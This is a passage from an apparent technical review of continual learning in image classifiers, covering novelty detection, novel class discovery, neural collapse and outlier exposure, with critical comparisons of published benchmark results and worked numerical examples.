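BUILD roughly matches the buffer-based versions on CIFAR-100 and does better on Tiny-ImageNet, though partly because of the choice of score. With energy and distance as the score, MORE-FW's AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet rises to 84.2%, but its accuracy falls to 60.0%. BUILD forgets more than MORE-FW, which Gupta and colleagues name as its main limitation. On CIFAR-100, BUILD needs about half the training time and memory that MORE does.

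The CIFAR-10 results are less dependable. For each of the four detectors, the published table lists the same AUROC for MORE with and without the distance factor, although the accuracies differ. This looks like a copying error.

The buffer-free results also rely on pretraining, which the networks in the two larger benchmarks did not have. A higher AUROC in these results is therefore not evidence that buffers harm detection.

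### How the test changes the score

Two of the learners, iCaRL and BiC, allow a rough comparison between foreign and future-class unknowns because both benchmarks trained them on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network and 2,000 stored images. The AUROC figures below are percentages computed from the largest softmax probability.

| Learner | Unknown samples | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
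| iCaRL | foreign (*OpenCIL*) | 68.4 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| iCaRL | future-class (Gupta and colleagues) | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| BiC | foreign (*OpenCIL*) | 69.7 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| BiC | future-class (Gupta and colleagues) | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.7 |

Future classes were harder to detect in every case, and the gap was widest with 20 tasks. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, since iCaRL's accuracy over 20 tasks was 58.2% in *OpenCIL* and 49.7% in the future-class benchmark. BiC is better evidence that future classes are harder to detect, because it was more accurate in the future-class benchmark (59.4% against 55.9%) but still detected unknown samples less well there. The future-class averages also leave out the last stage, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

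*OpenCIL* calls an outside dataset "near" if its content resembles the known classes and "far" if it looks very different. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, near datasets were no harder overall. Average AUROC for iCaRL was 70.3% on both kinds, and for BiC it was 71.6% on near datasets and 67.9% on far ones. The far group includes handwritten digits, which are easy to detect, but also textures and house numbers, which are harder to detect than CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, far datasets were easier for all four learners, by 1.4 to 5.4 points. The buffer-free study uses "near" for samples from other learned tasks and "far" for future classes, so its results shouldn't be compared with these.

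Gupta and colleagues also criticise *OpenCIL* for testing with equal numbers of known and unknown samples, which they consider unrealistic. The ratio is in fact constant over the sequence but differs between datasets. For CIFAR-100, it ranges from about 0.6 unknown samples per known one for textures to 3.4 for photographs of places. The ratio doesn't bias AUROC or FPR@95, because each treats known and unknown samples as separate groups. It does affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which the buffer-free study also reports. In that study's CIFAR-10 test, known samples make up 20% of the test data after the first task and 80% after the fourth. Random guessing would therefore score about 20% and then 80% on this measure, but 50% on AUROC both times.

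Average accuracy over a sequence of tasks can hide differences at the end. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, DER and iCaRL had nearly equal average accuracy, at 56.9% and 57.7%, but after the last task DER was at 34.9% and iCaRL at 44.3%. Someone choosing a network to deploy needs the final accuracy, and future-class tests can't provide an AUROC for that same point.

### Does detection follow accuracy?

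*OpenCIL* concludes that a more accurate learner isn't necessarily better at novelty detection. Gupta and colleagues cite the same benchmark as early evidence that detection gets worse as accuracy falls. Both statements fit the benchmark's results because each describes a different comparison.

When one learner handles the same classes in more steps, accuracy and AUROC usually fall together. Both fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons between neighbouring step sizes that can be made from *OpenCIL*'s averages. The two measures are less consistent with each other across different learners. On ImageNet-1K, WA was more accurate than BiC at every step size but always had a lower AUROC. The benchmark covers only four learners, which is too few to establish a general relationship.

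In Gupta and colleagues' results, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC depends heavily on which methods are included. With ten tasks, it is only 0.13 across the six incremental learners in the earlier table, but adding the joint network raises it to 0.75. They conclude that a strong learner is "necessary but not sufficient" for good detection. "Not sufficient" is well supported, since Learning without Forgetting was 14 points less accurate than DynamicER but had an AUROC three points higher. That result also makes "necessary" too strong as a general rule. The theorem that class-incremental learning requires good detection doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns telling learned tasks apart.

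The groups defined by Aljundi and colleagues help to explain when the two measures move together. If the network classifies a share $q$ of known samples correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ measure how well each group separates from the unknown samples. Suppose these are 0.85 and 0.55. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.64, although neither group has become harder to detect. But if misclassified samples still look familiar, with an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.80, the same loss of accuracy lowers AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.82. This happens when the network confidently mistakes old cats for cows. The confidence gap has the opposite effect, lowering old samples' scores while leaving their predicted classes unchanged.

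The buffer-free study shows especially clearly that accuracy and AUROC can diverge, because the trained weights stay the same. On Tiny-ImageNet in five tasks, MORE-FW had an accuracy of 63.4% and an AUROC of 81.2% using softmax probability and distance. With the energy score alone, accuracy fell to 44.2% but AUROC rose to 84.5%. The energy score was better at separating known from unknown samples, but worse at comparing the outputs of different tasks.

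### What a threshold cannot separate

A deployed system has to turn its familiarity score into a decision. The invented scores below are for a network that has learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses.

| Photograph | Network's prediction | Energy score | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | cow | 12 | accepts | accepts |
| Cat, remembered | cat | 9 | accepts | accepts |
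| Cat, forgotten | cow | 9 | accepts | accepts |
| Cat, forgotten | dog | 5 | accepts | rejects |
| House number | dog | 5 | accepts | rejects |

No threshold can separate the last two photographs, but they call for different responses. The network needs to relearn cats, an old class, while it never learned house numbers at all. If the system treats every rejected input as new, it may request labels for a class it already has. The other forgotten cat passes any threshold that accepts the remembered cat, so the detector doesn't flag the wrong prediction.

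FPR@95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of known samples, but it doesn't show which ones. With ten tasks of equal size, that 5% could be half the samples from task 1 and none from any other task. A system that keeps its original threshold as the scores of samples from old tasks fall may reject far more than 5%.

The ratio of known to unknown inputs doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect what share of the accepted inputs are unknown. With BER, FOSTER had an FPR@95 of 74.6% on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. Given 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown inputs, it would accept 950 known and 746 unknown ones, so 44% of the accepted inputs would be unknown. With 1,000 known and only 100 unknown inputs, that share would be 7%.

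Separating forgotten from unknown samples requires information beyond the current score. Aljundi and colleagues define a forgotten sample as one that an earlier version of the network classified correctly, which suggests using earlier versions as a source of that information. A system could keep a copy of the network from each task and check whether any of them would have accepted an input that the current network rejects. This would require extra storage and computation for every task, and it would fail whenever an old network was overconfident about unknown inputs.

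## When knowledge of known classes helps or harms the handling of unknown ones

The features a network learns from cats and dogs can help it reject photographs of foxes and wolves as unknown, or sort them into two new classes without labels. Researchers call the second task novel class discovery. Zhu and colleagues describe unknown samples that resemble known classes as especially hard to reject. But the same resemblance can make sorting easier, because features that tell cats from dogs may also tell foxes from wolves.

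### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. They trained three methods on small image benchmarks that hold back some classes as unknown, such as Tiny-ImageNet with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones.

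Differences between datasets may account for much of this correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to reject, while Tiny-ImageNet images are hard to classify and to reject. Pooling such datasets would produce a high correlation even if better classifiers were no better at rejection within each dataset.

A larger test by Vaze and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the known classes fixed. They took networks of many designs trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and tested each on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among the ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both sets. One vision transformer did not fit the pattern, but its pretraining had included classes treated as unknown in the test.

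Deliberately raising accuracy on known classes, through longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, also improved detection of unknown ones. An ordinary classifier trained this way, with its largest logit as the familiarity score, beat the best earlier results on four of six benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the training changes could also have improved detection directly.

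Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives a confidence of $p$, a share $p$ of its predictions are correct:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

One argument is that a more accurate network is probably better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. However, the definition of calibration covers only known classes. A network could correctly classify 90% of the photographs of known classes to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and still give a confidence of 0.99 to every photograph of a fox, an unknown class.

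Part of the link between accuracy on known classes and AUROC also comes from how AUROC is calculated. Misclassified known samples usually get lower familiarity scores than correctly classified ones, so having fewer of them raises AUROC even if the network scores unknown samples as before.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that logit-based detectors identify unknown objects by the absence of familiar features rather than by the presence of new ones. Suppose a network's "cat" logit adds 2 for each of three features: whiskers, pointed ears and slit pupils. A cat scores 6 and a truck scores 0. The truck's wheels don't affect its score because the network has no feature for wheels. A fox with the same three features as the cat also scores 6, while a cat with its head behind a cushion scores 0.

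Their main experiment used photographs of eight known kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and seven unknown kinds. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known kind and left the background sharp. A feature whose activity fell was responding to something in the object. They then measured how much such features contributed to the low logits of 857 photographs of unknown kinds.

Weak activity in the features that normally raise the logit explained nearly all the variation in novelty scores. Unknown objects could also have lowered the logit by activating features with negative weights, which would have been a sign of something new, but these features contributed almost nothing. In the photograph that the network scored as most novel, the features that normally raise the logit put it 6.2 below the average for known photographs, while the other three groups of features together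 contributed 1.3.

Dietterich and Guyer then tested three predictions. They expected the largest logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't pick out the features relevant to each class. The table shows AUROC.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
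| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| 6 from ImageNette | 4 from ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 less similar | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 similar | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

They also predicted that hiding a known object would make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.

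The third prediction concerns transfer from known classes. The paper compares a network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes with one trained on those ten plus 80 others, scoring both using only the logits of the ten. AUROC for rejecting ten unseen classes was 0.757 without the extra classes and 0.886 with them. The paper attributes the gain to more specialised features. But training on the extra classes also taught the network to keep the ten logits low for objects outside the ten classes, which could have improved rejection without better features. Freezing the larger network's features and training a new output layer on only the ten classes would separate these effects.

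### Confidence or missing features?

The calibration and familiarity explanations make the same prediction for most photographs, because a network that detects few familiar features usually also gives no class a high probability. They differ when a photograph's features are weak but still clearly favour one class. Suppose fog halves every feature of a cat photograph, so its logits for "cat" and "dog" fall from 6 and 1 to 3 and 0.5. The largest logit halves, but the softmax probability of "cat" falls only from 0.99 to 0.92. If most unknown samples have weak features that favour one class, as this photograph does, the largest logit should detect them much better than softmax probability does. If their features are strong but conflicting, softmax probability should do about as well.

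In the table, the largest logit is ahead on all five tests, but by only 0.005 to 0.033. Missing features therefore seem to carry some information that confidence does not, but most of what the logit detects also shows up as uncertainty.

Comparing networks with equal accuracy would be a more direct test. If a network trained with 80 extra classes rejected unknown samples better than an equally accurate one trained without them, accuracy could not explain the difference. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the extra classes would also improve classification, but they report only detection scores.

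Both explanations predict that a detector will miss unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer add that an unknown object can go unnoticed when a familiar one appears in the same photograph, and suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) applies this idea by taking the largest logit for each marked object in an image and averaging these values as one sign of novelty. It then combines the average with a separate estimate of how typical the whole image is.

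### When labels help to group new classes

In novel class discovery, the learner has labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images of new ones. It sorts the new images into clusters. To measure accuracy, researchers match the clusters to the true classes in whichever way gives the highest score. Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023) asked in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* whether the labels of the known classes always help.

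They first needed a measure of how relevant the known classes are. Their measure, transfer flow, starts with a classifier trained on the known classes and records the probabilities $p(x)$ it gives to each new image. It then compares these probabilities between every pair of new classes:

$$\text{T-flow} = \sum_{c \ne c'} P(c)\,P(c')\;\text{MMD}^2\bigl(p(X)\mid c,\;\; p(X)\mid c'\bigr)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of new images in class $c$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the distributions' averages. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives foxes average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and wolves 0.1 and 0.9. The squared distance is 0.98, and if the two classes are equally common, transfer flow is 0.49. If buses and trains both average 0.5 and 0.5, transfer flow is zero,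 because identical averages don't help to separate them. Li and colleagues used more sensitive forms of MMD, which make transfer flow zero only if $p(x)$ carries no information about the new class.

The test uses 240 ImageNet classes in 30 broad groups of eight, such as fruit, insects and footwear. Six classes from each of the first 15 groups went into labelled set L1 and the other two into unlabelled set U1. The other 15 groups supplied L2 and U2 in the same way. L1 is similar to U1 because both draw on the same groups, such as insects, while L2 has low similarity to U1. A third labelled set, half from L1 and half from L2, has medium similarity to both unlabelled sets.

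The table shows grouping accuracy in per cent for UNO, the strongest method tested. The control with no known classes uses only the unlabelled images.

| New classes | Similarity of known classes | Transfer flow | No known classes | Known images without labels | Known images with labels | Difference due to using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | high | 0.71 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 | +4.3 |
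| U1 | medium | 0.54 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 | +1.3 |
| U1 | low | 0.36 | 70.5 | 80.3 | 77.2 | −3.1 |
| U2 | high | 0.72 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 | −0.8 |
| U2 | medium | 0.50 | 71.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 | −3.2 |
| U2 | low | 0.33 | 71.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 | −7.8 |

Known classes always helped overall. Even when they had low similarity to the new classes, training on labelled known images gave an accuracy 6 to 7 points above the control. The labels did harm only in the sense that the same images gave higher accuracy without them. Li and colleagues suggest that training on labels discards information that doesn't help to separate the known classes but might have separated the new ones.

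The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two runs also differed in how they first trained and on which images. With labels, UNO first trained on the known images alone. Without labels, it first trained on both the known and the new images using self-supervision, which learns from the images themselves.

Another of their experiments used self-supervised pretraining throughout and varied only the weight of the true labels in later training. When similarity was low, using no labels beat using them at full weight by only about one point, and a weight of 0.25 beat both by two to three points. Much of the apparent harm may therefore have come from the change in pretraining. When similarity was high, accuracy rose as the weight of the labels increased.

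Results for two older methods, RS and NCL, also point to pretraining. On ImageNet, both did better without labels at every level of similarity, by 10 to 15 points for RS. If low similarity were the only cause of harm, labels should have helped when similarity was high.

Calculating transfer flow requires the true classes of the new images, so a learner can't use it to decide whether to rely on labels. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the true classes with clusters and compared the resulting scores for a network trained with labels and one trained without. The more accurate network had the higher score in four of the six cases. In the other two, the networks differed by only about one point.

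### A graph that links known and new classes

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?*, give a mathematical account of when known classes change the grouping. They treat every image, and every altered version of it, as a point in a graph. The weight of the edge between points $x$ and $x'$ is

$$w_{xx'} = \alpha \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\,\bar x' \sim P_i}\bigl[T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x')\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar x \sim P_u}\bigl[T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x)\bigr]$$

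where $T(x \mid \bar x)$ is the probability that cropping, blurring or recolouring image $\bar x$ produces $x$. The second term links two versions of the same new image. The first term is where labels enter: it links versions of any two images from the same known class $i$, however different they look. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

Sun and colleagues designed a training loss that is minimised by keeping only the $k$ strongest patterns in this graph, which are the leading eigenvectors of its normalised matrix. The network can group the new classes correctly if the pattern that separates them is one of these $k$.

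The example has four new objects: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The correct grouping is by colour. The network keeps two patterns. The strongest is shared by all four objects, and the second is either colour or shape, whichever has the larger eigenvalue. The table uses a similarity of 1 between an object and itself and 0 between objects that differ in both colour and shape.

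| Similarity from shared shape | Similarity from shared colour | Known object | Eigenvalue for colour | Eigenvalue for shape | Network groups by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | grey cylinder | 0.95 | 1.05 | shape |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | red cylinder | 1.08 | 1.05 | colour |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | grey cylinder | 1.05 | 0.95 | colour |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | grey cube | 1.05 | 1.08 | shape |

The grey cylinder shares nothing with the new objects, so it serves as a control. In the second row, the red cylinder strengthens the link between the red objects enough for colour to outweigh shape. In the last row, the grey cube makes shape outweigh colour, and a grouping that was correct without it becomes wrong. Known classes can therefore do harm by drawing attention to a property that doesn't define the new classes.

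A weak connection isn't enough to change the result. Let $t$ be the similarity between the known object and each red object. A theorem by Sun and colleagues implies that colour overtakes shape when

$$t > d\,\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\tau - d}}$$

where $\tau$ is the similarity from shared colour and $d$ is the amount by which the similarity from shared shape exceeds it. With the values in the second row, the threshold is 0.087, and the red cylinder's similarity of 0.15 exceeds it.

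The example has only one known object, though, so a label can't link it to another object of the same class. Adding the red cylinder without a label would create the same edges. The example therefore shows how extra images can help or harm, but it is less useful for explaining the effect of labels. Li and colleagues tested this distinction between images and labels.

The general theorem does cover known classes with many images. Let $y$ mark which new images belong to a given new class, and let $U^\flat$ and $L^\flat$ hold the values of the discarded patterns for the new and known images. The error $R$ in recovering $y$ from the features that the network keeps satisfies

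$$R \le \bigl\|(I - P_{L^\flat})\,U^{\flat\top} y\bigr\|^2$$

The vector $U^{\flat\top} y$ is the part of the correct grouping that lies in the discarded patterns, which Sun and colleagues call the ignorance space. The matrix $P_{L^\flat}$ picks out the part of this vector that the known images cover. If they cover all of it, the error is zero. A second bound contains the factor $1 - \kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between the missing information and what the known classes supply. A cosine of 0.8 makes this factor 0.36, while a cosine of 0 leaves it at 1, which gives no reduction. Both bounds are upper limits on error, so poor coverage removes the guarantee of help but doesn't prove harm. The proof that known data can do harm applies only to the example with coloured shapes.

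Their experiments found large benefits from labels. The table gives grouping accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, 5 known and 5 new classes | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 new | CIFAR-100, 50 known and 50 new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images only | 92.4 | 72.7 | 51.8 |
| New and known images, no labels | 93.7 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| New and known images, with labels | 97.5 | 85.9 | 64.0 |

With 50 known and 50 new classes, labels raised the score by 10.7 points here but lowered UNO's by 1.9 points in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of split. The results differ mainly because the runs without labels scored 53.3% here and 64.1% with UNO. Labels may add little once self-supervised training is good enough. The comparison is rough, because UNO with labels scored 52.9% here and 62.2% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

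### Neural collapse

Long training on labels often pulls the features of each class towards a single point and spreads the points for different classes as far apart as possible, a pattern called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the pattern appears earlier, but complete collapse requires training long after the network stops making errors on its training data.

Suppose one feature separates cats from dogs and another records whether a coat is spotted. Complete collapse keeps the first and discards the second, because spots don't help tell cats from dogs. All cats then lie at one point and all dogs at another, so an unfamiliar animal that lands between them is easy to reject. But if lions and leopards both land on the cat point, the network can't tell them apart, and a detector accepts both as known.

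Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both effects. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. They used the energy score for detection and measured transfer by training a new classifier on the network's features for each new dataset. Each network had an encoder trained to resist collapse, followed by a projector designed to encourage it. In the table, NC1 measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

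| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR@95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

To keep the encoder's features spread out, Harun and colleagues scaled them to length 1 and added a penalty to the loss: the negative logarithm of each feature's distance from its nearest neighbour. The penalty is 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a distance of 0.5. The projector has fixed weights that favour evenly spaced class means. Compared with an ordinary VGG17, the full design lowered FPR@95 from 94.9% to 65.1% and error on new classes from 49.5% to 41.9%. Accuracy on the known classes fell by less than half a point.

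The strength of collapse doesn't fully explain these gains. A one-layer projector had slightly stronger collapse than a two-layer one, with an NC1 of 0.375 against 0.393, but its FPR@95 was 87.4%. For ViT-Tiny, the new design had weaker collapse than the ordinary network in the layer used for detection, yet detection improved. The encoder and projector also differ in much more than collapse, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

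Later work has challenged the idea that clustering each class's features more tightly always improves detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a loss that forces features towards their class centres made detection worse, while scaling features to a fixed length improved it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that this collapse causes detectors to miss unknown images with simple geometric structure.

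Researchers even disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues showed. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse improves detection, whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection and that scaling partly repairs the damage. Scaling features to length 1 encourages collapse and also removes differences in length, so an improvement from scaling doesn't show which change was responsible. The evidence that collapse discards information useful for new classes is more consistent, and it fits Li and colleagues' explanation for the harm from labels.

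### When the known classes arrive in sequence

The main experiments in this section all trained on the known classes at once, and the grouping methods also kept the labelled images available while learning the new classes. A class-incremental learner has neither advantage, which changes each result differently.

Accuracy and detection are less reliably linked in sequential training than in joint training, where better features tend to improve both. In sequential training, the confidence gap can harm detection even when the model stays accurate. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, report only a weak relationship between OOD forgetting and accuracy on earlier tasks, though they tested only a few methods. Choosing the most accurate incremental learner is therefore a less dependable way to get good detection than the results of Vaze and colleagues suggest.

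Under the familiarity hypothesis, forgetting a class should have about the same effect as blurring its objects. If later training weakens the features for whiskers and pointed ears, or the weights that connect them to "cat", a clear photograph of a cat will look unfamiliar. The main result would be false alarms, with old classes flagged as unknown. This matches the iCaRL run in which the energy of old samples fell towards that of unknown ones. Repeating the blurring experiment after each task could show whether the features or the output weights are responsible.

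New tasks could also improve detection, as the 80 extra classes did for Dietterich and Guyer. But their network trained on all 90 classes together, so each extra photograph helped define the limits of the ten known classes while the network was still learning them. When tasks are learned in sequence, photographs of cows are added after most photographs of cats are no longer available, and any benefit has to outweigh the forgetting.

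The graph used for grouping loses most of its known images before the new ones arrive. Old classes can then influence the grouping only through the network's weights and whatever a replay buffer retains. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose forgetting reduces the similarity between the red cylinder and the red objects from 0.15 to 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.087, so shape again outranks colour and the known class no longer corrects the grouping. Forgetting could also remove a harmful influence, such as the grey cube's. Sun and colleagues don't model forgetting, so this is only an extension of their example. A learner that repeats discovery over many stages would also build on its own earlier mistakes.

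Strong neural collapse after task 1 may help the network reject cows while they are unknown, but it may also discard the features needed to learn cows in task 2. Harun and colleagues leave continual learning to future work, but Lanzillotta and colleagues study collapse in sequential training. They distinguish "shallow" forgetting, which affects only the network's outputs, from "deep" forgetting, in which the features themselves lose information. If forgetting is shallow, a new output layer or corrected scores could restore much of what the old classes contribute to rejection and grouping, but after deep forgetting the network has to relearn the lost features from old data.

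## When unknown samples help or harm the learning of known classes

Unknown samples can also affect how well a network learns and remembers the known classes. During task 2 of the running example, a trainer might add unlabelled photographs from the internet, or the cow photographs might have unlabelled cats and trucks in the background. What the network learns from these samples depends largely on the target output the trainer assigns to them.

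### Unlabelled photographs for distillation

Suppose a network that can tell cats from dogs must now learn to recognise cows and horses. Distilling the old network on only the new images passes on little of how it told cats from dogs. Distillation needs no labels, so the trainer can add any other photographs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, tested whether this reduces forgetting.

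Their network copies the outputs of three teachers. The previous network supplies probabilities for the old classes, and a separate network that learned only the current task supplies them for the new ones. Neither has compared an old class with a new one, so a third teacher combines the two. It keeps the previous network's highest probability, $p_{\max}$, and gives the new classes a total share of

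$$\varepsilon = (1 - p_{\max})\,\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{all}} - 1}$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{all}}$ count the new classes and all classes. The remaining old classes share what is left. Suppose the previous network gives a photograph of a fox 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", and the current-task network gives it 0.7 for "horse" and 0.3 for "cow". The new classes' share is 0.13, and the combined target is 0.80 for "dog", 0.07 for "cat", 0.09 for "horse" and 0.04 for "cow". The formula assumes that all classes except the top one are equally likely on average, which need not be true.

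At each stage, the method examines a million unlabelled images and keeps as many as there are labelled training images. It picks 70% of them at random, and the other 30% are those the previous network most confidently assigns to old classes. After the stage, it discards all the images it kept, so they take up no permanent memory. Lee and colleagues removed the test classes from the image collections, so the added images were meant to be unknowns from outside those classes.

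The table shows results for CIFAR-100 split into tasks of ten classes, with 2,000 stored images and ten runs. E2E is an earlier method that also combines replay with distillation. The last column adds accuracy and forgetting, which under the definitions used here gives the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, averaged over tasks.

| Method | Outside images | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
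|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | no | 59.5% | 16.9 | 76.4% |
| | yes | 61.2% | 17.0 | 78.2% |
| E2E | no | 62.6% | 12.8 | 75.4% |
| | yes | 64.3% | 12.7 | 77.0% |
| Three teachers | no | 65.0% | 12.1 | 77.1% |
| | yes | 68.1% | 7.7 | 75.8% |

Outside images raised accuracy for all three methods. Learning without Forgetting and E2E learned each new task slightly better but forgot just as much as before. The three-teacher method forgot much less, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

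The paper's headline figures, 15.8% higher accuracy and 46.5% less forgetting, are relative gains over E2E without outside images, on ImageNet classes learned in groups of five. Comparing the same three-teacher method with and without the images is a fairer measure of transfer. Adding the images raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 55.2% and reduced forgetting from 16.8 to 9.6 points.

The choice of images matters too. On CIFAR-100, random images alone gave an accuracy of 67.6% and forgetting of 9.0 points, while images that resembled old classes gave 66.0% and 7.8 points. Adding the two figures gives the accuracy just after learning, which was 76.6% with random images and 73.8% with images that resembled old classes. The latter therefore protected old classes but made new ones harder to learn. Both conditions used the same number of images, so additional training alone can't explain the difference.

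### Training against outliers

Outlier exposure adds a term to the ordinary classification loss. For each outside image $x'$, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use

$$\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p(c \mid x')\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of known classes. The term is smallest when every class has a probability of $1/k$. With four classes, a photograph of a truck with a probability of 0.97 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class has a loss of 3.46 before multiplying by $\lambda$. The minimum is 1.39.

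With the largest softmax probability as the score, this training raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The outliers didn't have to resemble the unknown samples in the test. For example, a house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers became better at rejecting emojis.

The variety of the unknown samples mattered more than their quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten outlier classes from CIFAR-100 and 85.1% with 30. Adding another 20 classes raised it by only 0.2 points. Images with added noise didn't help, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

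These experiments can't show whether outliers help or harm accuracy on known classes, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep that effect negligible. In the class-incremental benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, outlier exposure barely changed plain replay's accuracy but greatly reduced iCaRL's.

Yet the same kind of loss improved accuracy in the three-teacher method, where Lee and colleagues used it to make the current-task teacher uncertain about outside images and stored images of old classes. In a version without the combined teacher, this raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.0% and lowered forgetting from 11.2 to 10.7 points. Training the main network directly on this loss raised accuracy from 62.9% to 65.3%.

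The result may be better because this loss evens out probabilities only among the new classes, not between old and new ones. Some of the gain may come from the stored images, which MORE also uses as examples to reject.

Outliers that belong to a known class give the network contradictory targets. Suppose cat photographs occur with frequency $a$ among the labelled images and $b$ among the outliers. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, the combined loss is smallest when

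$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{a + \lambda b/k}{a + \lambda b}$$

With four classes, $\lambda = 0.5$, and labelled and unlabelled cats equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.75. If unlabelled cats are ten times as common as labelled ones, which could happen with a small replay buffer, it falls to 0.375. "Cat" is still the most likely class in this idealised case, but cats look less familiar to the model and small errors can now change the prediction.

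Outliers from a later class have the right target at first, because before task 2 the network should be uncertain whether a cow is a cat or a dog. But it may learn to represent cows, trucks and foxes alike because they all have the same target, and then have to separate them later. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test this. The "other" class in the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues reduced later forgetting, but that shows protection of old classes and is little evidence of how easily the network learns new ones.

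### Reserving room for later classes

A trainer can also prepare for new classes without any outside images. *Forward Compatible Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting with a large first task and later tasks that have only a few images per class. Methods for this setting often freeze the feature extractor after the first task and represent each later class by the mean of its features, called a prototype. If the first classes fill the feature space, later prototypes land close to them.

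FACT adds virtual prototypes to the first task as placeholders. For a cat photograph, the ordinary loss makes "cat" the most likely class among all real and virtual ones. A second loss leaves out "cat" and makes the nearest virtual prototype the most likely of the rest. Suppose the remaining logits are 1 for "dog", 2 for placeholder A and 0.5 for placeholder B. Their probabilities are 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14, so a training step raises the score for A and lowers the other two. This moves cats away from dogs and towards the reserved region, which keeps real classes compact and apart.

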